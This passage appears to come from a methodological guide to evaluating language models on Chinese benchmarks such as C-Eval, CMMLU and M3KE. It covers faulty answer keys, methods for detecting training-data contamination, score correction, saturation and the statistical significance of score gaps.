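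Chinese researchers tried free answers much earlier, before models could mark them reliably. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced CG-Eval, which has 11,000 questions in 55 fields, including those tested in the exams for doctors, lawyers and accountants. Models define a term, write a short answer or work through a calculation. For definitions and short answers, the prompt gives an approximate character count based on the length of the reference answer.

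CG-Eval scores these written answers by their resemblance to the reference:

score = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.25 × ROUGE + 0.25 × chrF + 0.3 × semantic similarity.

BLEU and ROUGE count the short runs of words that the two texts share, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. For semantic similarity, another model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program measures how close the lists are. In most of the calculations, a correct result earns the full mark, while a wrong one can earn up to 0.3, depending on how closely the working resembles the reference solution.

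An answer's resemblance to a reference text is a poor measure of whether it is correct. Suppose the reference says that a more convex Lorenz curve means a larger Gini coefficient. A model that writes "smaller" gets the relationship backwards but shares nearly all of its words with the reference, while a model that explains the point correctly in its own words shares few of them. As one might expect from such a measure, the scores fell in a narrow range for models that differed so much in ability. GPT-4 came first of 19 models with 37.9, and the weakest scored 25.5. A score of 37.9 is also hard to interpret, because it is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

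Anyone who can run a model can do a modern version of the check. The tester picks 100 items that make sense without their options, has the model answer them freely, and has a second model compare the answers with the key. The tester also marks about 30 answers by hand to see whether the second model is reliable. The model then answers the same 100 items with the options. If it got 60 right without them, blind guessing on the other 40 should add about ten. A gain of 20 would mean that the options also help it a good deal in other ways.

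### Wrong answer keys

Benchmark builders copy questions from many sources, and some of the answers they copy are wrong. The best evidence comes from MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, against the original source where they could find it. More than 9 percent of the 5,700 questions in the resulting labelled set, MMLU-Redux, had some fault. After weighting the subjects to represent the whole of MMLU, the researchers estimated that 6.49 percent of its questions are faulty.

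The faults are of several kinds:

| Fault | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics item refers to "equation 16", which nobody copied |
| Garbled options | In some chemistry items, the second line of the question became option A, and option D disappeared |
| No correct option | Someone may have cut five options to four and removed the right one |
| Several correct options | A logic item accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same |
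| Wrong answer in the key | The letter in the key does not match the source |

The faults were spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. In one item, the American army goes to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Logical fallacies and college chemistry had faults in more than 20 percent of questions. These figures depend on judgement, and in virology the experts agreed well, but far from perfectly, on which questions were faulty. For some questions about world statistics, reputable sources contradicted each other.

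There is less evidence about the Chinese benchmarks. CMMLU estimates that around 2 percent of its items are faulty, which is much lower than the figure for MMLU, but the estimate leaves out unclear questions. It also relies on answers found online, where a copy of a question may well repeat the same mistake. C-Eval avoids one of the faults in the table because its builders deleted only options that the key marked as wrong. Its test answers are private, which protects them from copying but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

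Errors in the answer key put a ceiling on the score. If the key is wrong for a share e of the items, a perfect answerer scores 1 − e. The ceiling is 98 percent when e is 2 percent, and about 93.5 percent when e is 6.49 percent. For other kinds of fault the ceiling is a little higher, because a perfect answerer can match the key by luck. If two options are correct and the key lists only one, picking between them at random earns half a mark on average.

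For a less than perfect model, let a be its accuracy by a correct key, and suppose that its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On items with a wrong key, it gets credit only when it happens to make the same mistake as the key, so

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3.

If the share of wrong keys, e, is 6.49 percent, a model that would score 60 percent with correct keys scores 57.0, and one that would score 90 scores 84.4. Wrong keys lower the scores of good models more than those of weak ones and shrink the gaps between models by about 9 percent.

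A score well above the ceiling would be odd, because a model can only reach it by repeating the key's mistakes. Gema and colleagues found something similar in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that those models may have memorised the questions. It is also possible that many of the faults were mild enough that a model could still pick the answer the examiner wanted.

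Some benchmarks are corrected after release. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of AA-Omniscience after revising ambiguous and erroneous questions and removing those that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of the easy questions. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so a published score should include the version number.

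To look for wrong keys, a tester can run three strong models from different developers on the questions whose answers are public. When all three give the same answer and it differs from the key, a subject expert should look up the correct answer. This finds mistakes quickly but doesn't give the error rate, because it misses every faulty question on which the models disagree or happen to match the key. To estimate the rate, the expert has to check a random sample of questions. If six out of 200 have wrong keys, e is about 3 percent and the ceiling is about 97 percent.

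### Do the rankings survive?

People mostly use leaderboards to choose between models, so a test can still be useful if it ranks them correctly, even if every score is wrong. Chandak and colleagues accept that ranking probably matters more for public benchmarks. In theory, the ranking should be fairly reliable. Blind guessing and a few random errors in the key affect every model's score by the same rule, so a better model should still score higher on average.

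The shuffled options from M3KE allow a test of this. In arts and humanities, the six models scored as follows, in percent, with their rank in brackets:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B | 56.8 (1) | 53.2 (1) |
| Qwen-7B | 54.6 (2) | 50.4 (2) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.4 (3) | 44.6 (5) |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 49.0 (4) | 47.3 (3) |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 47.8 (5) | 45.8 (4) |
| ChatGLM-6B | 30.8 (6) | 30.2 (6) |

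The top two models and the last one kept their places, while Baichuan2-7B dropped two places. It also dropped two places in social sciences and in the group of other subjects. In natural sciences, Qwen-7B lost first place to ChatGLM2-6B, which it had led by only half a point.

Leaving out the answer options changed the models' ranking more. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, several of OpenAI's and Anthropic's small chat models moved up, and some open models fell a long way, including a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Some of these changes were too large to be due to chance. Chandak and colleagues find this pattern plausible because companies tune their commercial models for conversation. The changes matter to buyers because people rarely give a chat model four options to choose from.

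The largest changes of rank come from MMLU-Redux, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology after the faulty questions were removed. However, the first ranking covered a long list of models and the second only ten, among which Llama had originally been eighth. Only 43 sound questions were left, and the final scores ranged from 86 percent (37 right answers) to 93 percent (40), a gap of three questions between last place and first.

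Errors in the answer key can't explain another of their examples, GPT-4's fall from 91 percent to 43 in human sexuality. Even if this subject had been as faulty as virology, and GPT-4 had matched the key on every faulty question, it would still have scored 79 percent on the rest. Something else must have differed between the two runs, probably the way the program read the answers. Professional law is a fairer example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed in first place, while Qwen2-72B rose from ninth of the ten models to second.

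All of these changes are in MMLU's five worst subjects, so rankings by overall score should change much less. To check a ranking, a reader can drop the known faulty items, shuffle the options and rank the models again. If the leader is still ahead by a similar margin, these faults are unlikely to explain its lead.

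## Checking whether a model was trained on the questions

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. But a model can also be trained on a question without retaining any of it. Most detection methods look for signs that a model was trained on the questions. Measuring how many points it gained from them is a separate and harder problem.

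### From a stray question to training on the test

Contamination comes in several grades. For the acid-and-alkali question from C-Eval, they would look like this:

| Grade | In the training data | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | A forum post in which a pupil asks for help | Usually small, since only the wording is familiar |
| Question with answer | A practice paper with the solution, 9:1 | The model can recall 9:1 without setting up the equation |
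| Paraphrase or translation | The same exercise in other words or in English | Much the same, but a search for the exact words finds nothing |
| Deliberate training | The benchmark itself, many times over | The model can learn the whole answer key, mistakes included |

Training on a chemistry textbook that explains pH is not contamination, because the exam is meant to test that kind of learning. Using the training split that some benchmarks publish for developers is not contamination either.

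A developer can train a model on test questions without meaning to. Many of C-Eval's questions were already online in 2022, before the benchmark existed, so anyone who gathered web pages that year could not have known to filter them out. Test questions can also come from ready-made datasets. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, found test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, in its training data. It traced them to a recommended mathematics dataset of more than 2 million samples and withdrew the GSM8K results of its Aquila2-34B models.

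### Searching for the questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. A program cuts each question into runs of consecutive words and looks for the same runs in the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. For PaLM, Google flagged an item if at least 70 percent of its eight-word runs appeared in the training data.

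Searching the training data for text that overlaps with the benchmark misses reworded and translated questions. It can also flag a question that was not in the training data, such as a literature question that quotes a famous poem. The search also requires access to the training data, which most developers do not release.

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched two large open collections of training text for questions from seven benchmarks. Volunteers compared 100 of the questions with the closest documents and judged 23 to be contaminated. ChatGPT's ratings of how close the texts were in meaning agreed with the volunteers' judgments better than measures of shared words did. But the search took two to three minutes per question, so a benchmark the size of C-Eval would take about three weeks.

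Outsiders can search the web instead. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, did this for C-Eval and five English benchmarks:

1. They inserted the right answer into each question to make a single passage, and left out the distractors.
2. They searched for the passage with Bing, within the period of the model's training data.
3. They checked whether the matching page was in Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in training data.
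4. They labelled the item as clean, as question only, or as question with answer, allowing for small differences in wording.

The archive contained 616 of the 1,346 questions in C-Eval's validation split, or 45.8 percent, and for 547 of them the page also had the answer. The share of questions found was 29.1 percent for MMLU and 1.1 percent for WinoGrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch. The C-Eval team's preference for mock exams in PDF files therefore did not keep the questions off the web. The team split the questions at random, so the test split is probably about as exposed, even though its answer key is private.

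Blocking the source pages during data collection doesn't help much either. MMLU's creators published a list of pages for developers to exclude, but it covered only 1.5 percent of the contaminated cases that Li, Guerin and Lin found, because the questions had spread to other sites.

They then compared how five models did on clean C-Eval questions and on those that were online with their answers, in percent:

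| Model | Clean | Online with answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 67.2 | 81.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 56.2 | 62.9 | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 55.1 | 58.9 | +3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.6 | +2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.2 | 46.1 | −1.1 |

With groups of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points, so only Yi-6B's gap is clearly too large to be chance. Memorisation is the likelier explanation for it. The questions found online could instead be easier, because standard exercises spread more widely, but then Mistral, a mainly English model, should also have scored higher on them, and it didn't. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one comparison model. Even if memorisation explains the whole gap, it would have raised Yi-6B's score on the full split by about six points, from 67 to 73 percent.

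OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment*, a guide to the Chinese testing platform, includes these labels for C-Eval, so anyone who runs the benchmark there can get a separate score for each group. In the guide's example output, Yi-6B scores 53.7 percent on clean science and engineering questions and 85.6 percent on leaked ones, but the gap in the social sciences is only 81.6 to 83.1. A leak presumably adds little where the model can already answer most of the questions. The guide considers contamination light if a model scores about the same on all three groups, but the question-only group has just 69 items, so its score can easily be off by ten points.

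The label "contaminated" also means only that a page was available to developers, who may have filtered it out before training, so it doesn't prove that a model was trained on the question. A question labeled clean may still have appeared in private data that a company bought or wrote.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model tends to predict text better if it has been trained on that text. This is usually measured by the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. In 2023, the developers of Skywork, a Chinese-English model, had GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K and compared the loss on these with the loss on the real test. If the loss is clearly lower on the real test, the model may have been trained on it.

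OpenCompass offers this check as well and prints results for eight models, including these five:

| Model | Training split | Test split | New problems | Test minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.55 | +0.01 |
| Yi-6B | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 | +0.13 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 | −0.12 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.35 | −0.19 |

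(The guide calls these figures perplexities, but a perplexity cannot be below 1, so they must be losses.)

Aquila2-34B, whose leak BAAI confirmed, has the largest negative gap of the eight models. This supports the method about as well as one real case can. The result for Qwen-14B is harder to interpret. Its very low loss on the training split suggests that it trained on that split, which is allowed. The same people wrote the test problems in the same style, so some of its −0.12 gap may come from familiarity with the style.

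Problems generated by GPT-4 were more predictable to Qwen-7B than the real ones, by 0.13, which gives an idea of how much the gap can vary for reasons other than a leak. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. OpenCompass supports it only for GSM8K. To use it on C-Eval, a tester would have to commission new exam questions in dozens of subjects.

### Guessing a hidden distractor

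A model can use knowledge of chemistry to answer a chemistry question, but it can't deduce exactly which wrong answers the examiner made up. Deng and colleagues therefore tested models by showing them a question and its correct answer, hiding one of the wrong answers, and asking for the missing text. They first removed questions with options that were easy to infer, such as "true" and "false", or with two very similar options.

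ChatGPT supplied the exact wrong answer option 52 percent of the time on MMLU, and GPT-4 did so 57 percent of the time. Neither model scored above 12 percent on five other benchmarks. As a check, the team trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, and its success rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

A model that supplies the hidden option may still have made an informed guess. One question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The answer is China, and ChatGPT correctly supplied the hidden option "Drug traffickers", but a newspaper reader might have guessed that too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed a small share of the hidden distractors even in newly generated questions, though far fewer than in existing benchmarks. A tester should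 therefore measure the success rate on new questions first and count only success above that rate.

Looser matching rules make lucky hits more likely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) repeats the test on 513 MMLU questions and six models. It flags a question if the guess shares at least half of its tokens with the original, so one matching word is enough for a two-word option.

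Failing the test doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the questions, either. LLaMA 2-13B got 0 percent on MMLU, but most of the several other open models that Deng and colleagues tried repeated the correct answer instead of giving the missing wrong option. For models like these, a rate of zero shows only that they didn't follow the instructions. The method's advantage is that it requires only the ability to prompt the model.

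### Twenty-four orders of the same options

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the most extensive leakage study of the Chinese benchmarks, checks whether a model favours the published order of the answer options. One example is a biology question that asks which of four things is not a connective tissue: ligaments, muscle, blood or cartilage. The options can be arranged in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and none makes more sense than another. But a model that has memorised the question should assign the highest probability to the published order.

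For each order, the tester writes out the question with its options and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Order of the options | Log probability |
|---|---|
| Ligaments, muscle, blood, cartilage (as published) | −38.1 |
| Cartilage, muscle, ligaments, blood | −42.2 |
| Blood, cartilage, muscle, ligaments | −43.0 |
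| The other 21 orders | −43.1 to −45.6 |

The published order leads by 4.1, which makes it about 60 times as probable as the runner-up (e to the power of 4.1). Ni and colleagues flag an item whenever the published order comes first, by any margin. A model that has never seen the item will still rank that order first by chance once in 24 times, or 4.2 percent of the time, so one flagged item doesn't show that the model was trained on it. Out of 1,000 items, about 42 should be flagged by chance, and rarely more than 55, so chance would not explain a much higher count.

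A model's preference for one order of the options need not come from a leak, because some orders are more natural than others. The Lorenz curve question, for example, lists both "larger" options before both "smaller" ones, and a model may well prefer that order without having seen it before. Numbers in ascending order raise the same problem.

Ni and colleagues tested the method by training a model on 500 of 1,000 questions and then checking all 1,000. The rates at which it flagged the other 500 follow from their figures:

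| Model and benchmark | Passes over the questions | Trained items flagged | Other items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 1 | 62% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 10 | 97% | 15% |
| Qwen2-7B, CMMLU | 1 | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen2-7B, CMMLU | 10 | 100% | 5% |

On CMMLU, the false-positive rate was close to the 4.2 percent expected by chance. On MMLU it was four to five times as high, either because many of the answer options have a natural order or because LLaMA2 had already been trained on some of the questions. After the model had trained on CMMLU questions for a single pass, the method missed three-quarters of them.

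A second version of the test covers the case in which someone shuffled the options before training, so that the order in the training data differs from the published one. It flags an item if any one order is far more probable than the rest. This kind of contamination is harder to detect. After one training pass the test was right about half the time, no better than chance, and after ten passes it was right 80 percent of the time on MMLU and 85 percent on CMMLU.

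The team then applied both versions to 35 open models and four benchmarks:

- **C-Eval.** The five models with the strongest signs of leakage all came from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-14B and Qwen2-7B.
- **CMMLU.** By the published order, nearly every model came out at about 4 percent, the level of pure luck. The second version flagged far more items, again with the Qwen models on top.
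- **MMLU.** The models differed little. Qwen2-72B and Qwen1.5-110B came first, followed by three Yi models.
- **CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark.** The published order came first for 42 percent of the questions with Qwen2-72B. The Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models.

GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B showed the fewest signs of leakage on C-Eval, CMMLU and MMLU. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to have higher rates of apparent leakage, perhaps because they were trained on more data and memorized more of it.

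The CMB result is the strongest of these. Its questions have five options, which can be arranged in 120 orders, so luck would account for less than 1 percent. Options that fall in a natural order can't explain the gap between models, since every model was given the same questions. Qwen2-72B was almost certainly trained on a good part of CMB or of the exam papers it draws on.

The CMMLU result is much weaker. Ni and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's builders shuffled the answer options after collecting them, or that developers shuffled their training data. If the builders did it, a model that has memorized a different order learned the questions from the original exam papers, not from the CMMLU file. But the second version of the test also raises many false alarms. In the trial with Qwen2-7B, it flagged 16 to 22 percent of the questions outside the training set. We should therefore expect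 a rate well above 4 percent on CMMLU even without a leak, and only the differences between models are very informative.

The share of flagged questions also isn't the same as the share of leaked ones. Suppose the test flags 10 percent of a benchmark's questions because their published order comes first. If it flags 4.2 percent of clean questions by chance and catches nearly all leaked ones, about 6 percent of the questions have leaked. If it catches only 26 percent of leaked questions, as it did after one training pass over CMMLU, about 26 percent of the benchmark has leaked.

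### How well the detectors work

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared three detectors on models that they had contaminated themselves. They picked 600 questions that a model got wrong and found unfamiliar, trained it on half of them, and had each detector sort the 600. On a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, the results on MMLU for four models were:

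| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Published order against shuffled orders | 79–85 |
| The model writes out the options, and a program compares them with the originals | 82–88 |
| The model answers from the last seven words of the question | 51–69 |

A detector that flagged everything would score 67, so the third is useless. The second needs no token probabilities, so it works on commercial models. On the full MMLU, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B most often, in line with what Ni and colleagues had found for the Qwen family by other means. It flagged 35 percent of the questions for a DeepSeek model and very few for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, it flagged a question even if the model reproduced only one of the four options, which a capable model can sometimes guess.

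Hidayat and colleagues also reduced the computation the shuffling method needs by comparing the options two at a time. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, this takes 90 comparisons instead of 3.6 million.

These models were trained on the leaked questions ten times, which makes detection much easier. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four simple detectors that use token probabilities on models trained on MMLU questions between one and 256 times. Given one leaked and one clean question, the detectors picked the leaked one 53 to 56 percent of the time if the model had been trained on it once, which is barely better than guessing, and over 99 percent of the time if it had been trained on it 64 times or more.

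Training on the questions can sometimes be proved statistically. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random order. If the model never saw the file, neither order should be favored, so the test can guarantee a limit on its rate of false alarms. The test found little evidence of strong, widespread contamination in four public models, all from 2023 or earlier.

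### Rewording the questions for Chinese models

A different approach is to change the questions and see whether the score holds up. Liu and colleagues, who shuffled the options of M3KE, also had GPT-4 reword its questions. These are the results in the social sciences, in percent:

| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 36.5 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 53.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 |
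| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2 | 55.9 | 39.7 |
| InternLM-7B | 58.6 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9 | 54.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 56.9 | 42.4 |

Rewording the questions lowered the five newer models' scores by 12 to 26 points, far more than shuffling did. ChatGLM-6B, which came out before M3KE, lost only three points. We would expect this difference if the newer models had memorised the questions, but it could have other causes. ChatGLM-6B originally scored not far above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-4's rewording may also have made some questions vaguer or a worse match for their answer options, which would lower the score of any model that could answer the originals.

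The same researchers found that each new version of ChatGLM could reproduce more of a question's options from the question alone. They then trained the original ChatGLM-6B directly on M3KE, with up to all of the questions, and it still mostly trailed its two successors. The extra training was probably too light to simulate a serious leak, so this result doesn't show that the successors learned more than the test. A model that had memorised every answer would have scored close to 100 percent, but the retrained model mostly scored below ChatGLM2-6B, which got only between 41 and 64 percent, depending on the subject area and school level.

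### How many points exposure adds

To measure the gain itself, researchers need to know what the model would have scored without the leak. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, arranged this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each has four options, and the right one depends on an arbitrary assignment that no amount of skill can reveal. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half. Every task thus has a score from a copy that had seen its answer and from one that hadn't. With two models and two programming languages, the results in percent were:

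| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 |

Exposure clearly caused these gains. They were almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names and structure of the data also changed. A leak of the original questions can therefore raise scores on a reworded benchmark. But the gains can't be used to correct C-Eval scores, because each answer appeared 64 times in the training data and Singh chose how strongly the extra training acted on each model. Even with that much exposure, the models got most of the tasks wrong.

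In ordinary training, how well a model memorises benchmark questions depends heavily on when they appear and how much other text surrounds them. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of paired models, one of each pair trained on plain text and the other on the same text with benchmark questions mixed in up to 256 times. The larger models memorised questions after fewer repeats. Memorisation was weaker when the same questions were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. By the end of training, the small models tested had forgotten questions that appeared only in the first quarter, and they remembered questions from the last quarter best. Finding a question in an old web archive is therefore weaker evidence of an inflated score than finding it in the text used for the final stage of training.

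Contamination may matter less to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and paraphrased questions from four English benchmarks. They first checked the method on small Llama-2 models that others had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions did 18.7 points better on the original wording than on the paraphrase, relative to a clean model. Models trained only on the permitted training split showed no such advantage.

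Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, including several from the Qwen, Yi and InternLM families. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an advantage on the original questions that newly written questions confirmed. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on GSM8K, which was 16.4 points compared with the paraphrases and 6.1 compared with the new questions.

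This gives limited reassurance about rankings. The method compares models with one another, so it can't detect a gain that all of them share. The title's claim of "inflates scores" therefore rests on earlier work and on the deliberately contaminated models. The public models date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmarks did not include C-Eval or CMMLU. There is less reason to expect the gains to cancel out on CMB, where one family of models differs so much from the rest. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also reports suspicious gains that are widespread but differ from model to model, so two similar scores may not deserve the same trust.

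The experiments suggest that a leak can raise a score by anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. The 14-point gap for Yi-6B on C-Eval is within that range, but it comes from comparing scores on different questions, and the MMLU scores from the same study show no consistent gap.

### Correcting a score

Wei and colleagues show that dropping leaked questions can give a misleading score. Suppose a model correctly answers 42 of 60 clean questions and 38 of 40 leaked ones, for a total of 80 percent. Without the leaked questions, its score is 70 percent. But if the leaked questions were harder, and the model would have got only 20 of them right without the leak, its true score on all 100 questions is 62 percent.

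In practice, nobody knows for certain which questions leaked. The correction that worked best in many of their simulations replaces the result on each question with

p × q + (1 − p) × y,

where p is the estimated probability that the question leaked, q is the estimated chance that the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average over all questions is the corrected score. If p is near zero, the actual result counts, and if it is near one, the estimate takes its place.

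Wei and colleagues propose that developers estimate p by adding a few test questions to the training data at known rates and checking how a detector responds to them. Ten such questions were enough for the simplest detectors, but estimating q takes far more data. Only the developer can do any of this, and it has to plan before training starts.

An outsider can still roughly estimate a leak's effect by comparing models. The tester has subject experts reword 200 questions and check that the answers still hold, then runs the suspect model and several others on both versions. If the others lose four points on average and the suspect loses 12, the leak probably raised the suspect's original score by about eight points. Subtracting the others' loss is essential because rewording alone can make questions harder. On one of Xiao and Cheng's benchmarks, models that hadn't been trained on the questions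 scored 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

The check fails if the model has also trained on reworded questions. In the same study, models trained on the paraphrases did about nine points worse on the original wording, relative to a clean model, so the check did not flag them. Only newly written questions revealed the training, with a gap of 33 points.

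## Comparing two scores, and telling when a test is saturated

When C-Eval came out in May 2023, the best model got a third of the questions wrong. By early 2026 the leading models got about 7 percent wrong, and their scores were often less than a point apart. A gap that small may mean one model is better, or only that the test's questions happened to suit it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and nobody can tell them apart any more.

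### From 66 to 93 percent

Testers usually give base models solved examples and often give chat models none, so scores for the two should be tracked separately over time. The last score below comes from *DeepSeek-V4*, and Kimi K2's comes from LLM Stats' *C-Eval*, a leaderboard of scores reported by developers. The rest come from LLM Reference's *C-Eval*, a similar page that also records test settings. Every score was measured with five solved examples, except possibly Kimi K2's, for which LLM Stats gives no setting.

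| Base model | Released | C-Eval score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | 2023 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 2023 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 2023 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 2024 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 90.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 93.1 |

Most of the rise came early. The best score in the table was already 83.3 at the end of 2023, and it has risen only three points since the end of 2024. Some of the progress comes from larger models, as Baichuan-7B has 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion.

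Scores on CMMLU rose similarly. GPT-4 led the early results with about 71 percent, and DeepSeek's three latest base models score 88.9, 90.4 and 90.8 with five examples. AGIEval scores have more room to rise. The same three models score between 80.1 and 83.1 on it without examples, compared with GPT-4's 58.4 in 2023.

These are C-Eval scores for models with further training:

| Model | Released | C-Eval score (percent) |
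|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 Chat | 2024 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 2024 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2026 | 93.3 |

GPT-4's score is for the test split, with no examples in the prompt. The developers reported the other figures themselves, and the test settings are less clear. For instance, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a copy of Alibaba's description of the model, states that the model reasons by default but doesn't specify which split of C-Eval Alibaba used.

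The three DeepSeek scores from 2024 and 2025 show how much the test setup and later training can affect a score. DeepSeek built the V3 chat model and R1-Zero from the same base model, which scored 90.1. The chat model scored 86.5, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error, scored 92.8. The chat model probably lost points because of the test setup or a habit of answering without working the problem through, since it is unlikely to have forgotten so much Chinese chemistry and law.

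In late 2024 the best foreign models were far behind on C-Eval. DeepSeek's report gives 76.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76.0 for GPT-4o. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.5 in February 2026, it printed these scores:

| Model | C-Eval score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 |

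So GPT-4 got five times as many questions wrong as these leaders do. Some of the improvement may come from training on the questions.

### How much of a gap is luck

C-Eval's questions are a sample of all the exam questions its builders could have collected. With a different sample, the same model would get a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a model with score s on n questions, it is

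SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

Luck affects both scores in a comparison, so the standard error of the difference is larger:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

By convention, a gap counts as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by more than that only one time in 20. Take Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B, with scores of 93.3 and 91.4 percent. Whether the gap of 1.9 points is convincing depends on the split:

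| | Test split | Validation split |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,342 | 1,346 |
| Standard error of 93.3 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Standard error of 91.4 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Gap in standard errors | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Likely range of the true gap (95 percent) | 1.2 to 2.6 points | −0.1 to 3.9 points |

If the two percentages come from the test split, Qwen3.6-Plus is clearly better at questions like these, but if they come from the validation split, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A reader who doesn't know which split was used can't tell whether the difference is significant.

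DeepSeek uses a simpler rule and treats scores in its tables as level if they differ by no more than 0.3 points. That threshold is too small for some benchmarks. V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by 0.4 points on CMMLU, which counts as a difference under this rule but is only about one standard error. Their one-point gap on C-Eval is three standard errors if measured on the test split and one if measured on the validation split.

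The formula covers only the luck of the questions. It leaves out differences in prompts, in the rules for reading answers and in the software, which can easily be larger. DeepSeek has itself printed both 78.0 and 78.6 for what appears to be the same V2 chat model. Adding questions doesn't reduce this kind of error, so a gap of 5.6 standard errors between two teams' figures can still come from the setup. (The formula is also for a pooled percentage. C-Eval averages over subjects instead, which changes the standard error a little.)

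### Comparing models question by question

Both models answered the same questions, so if the test happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change. The calculation above doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each model answered a different set of questions.

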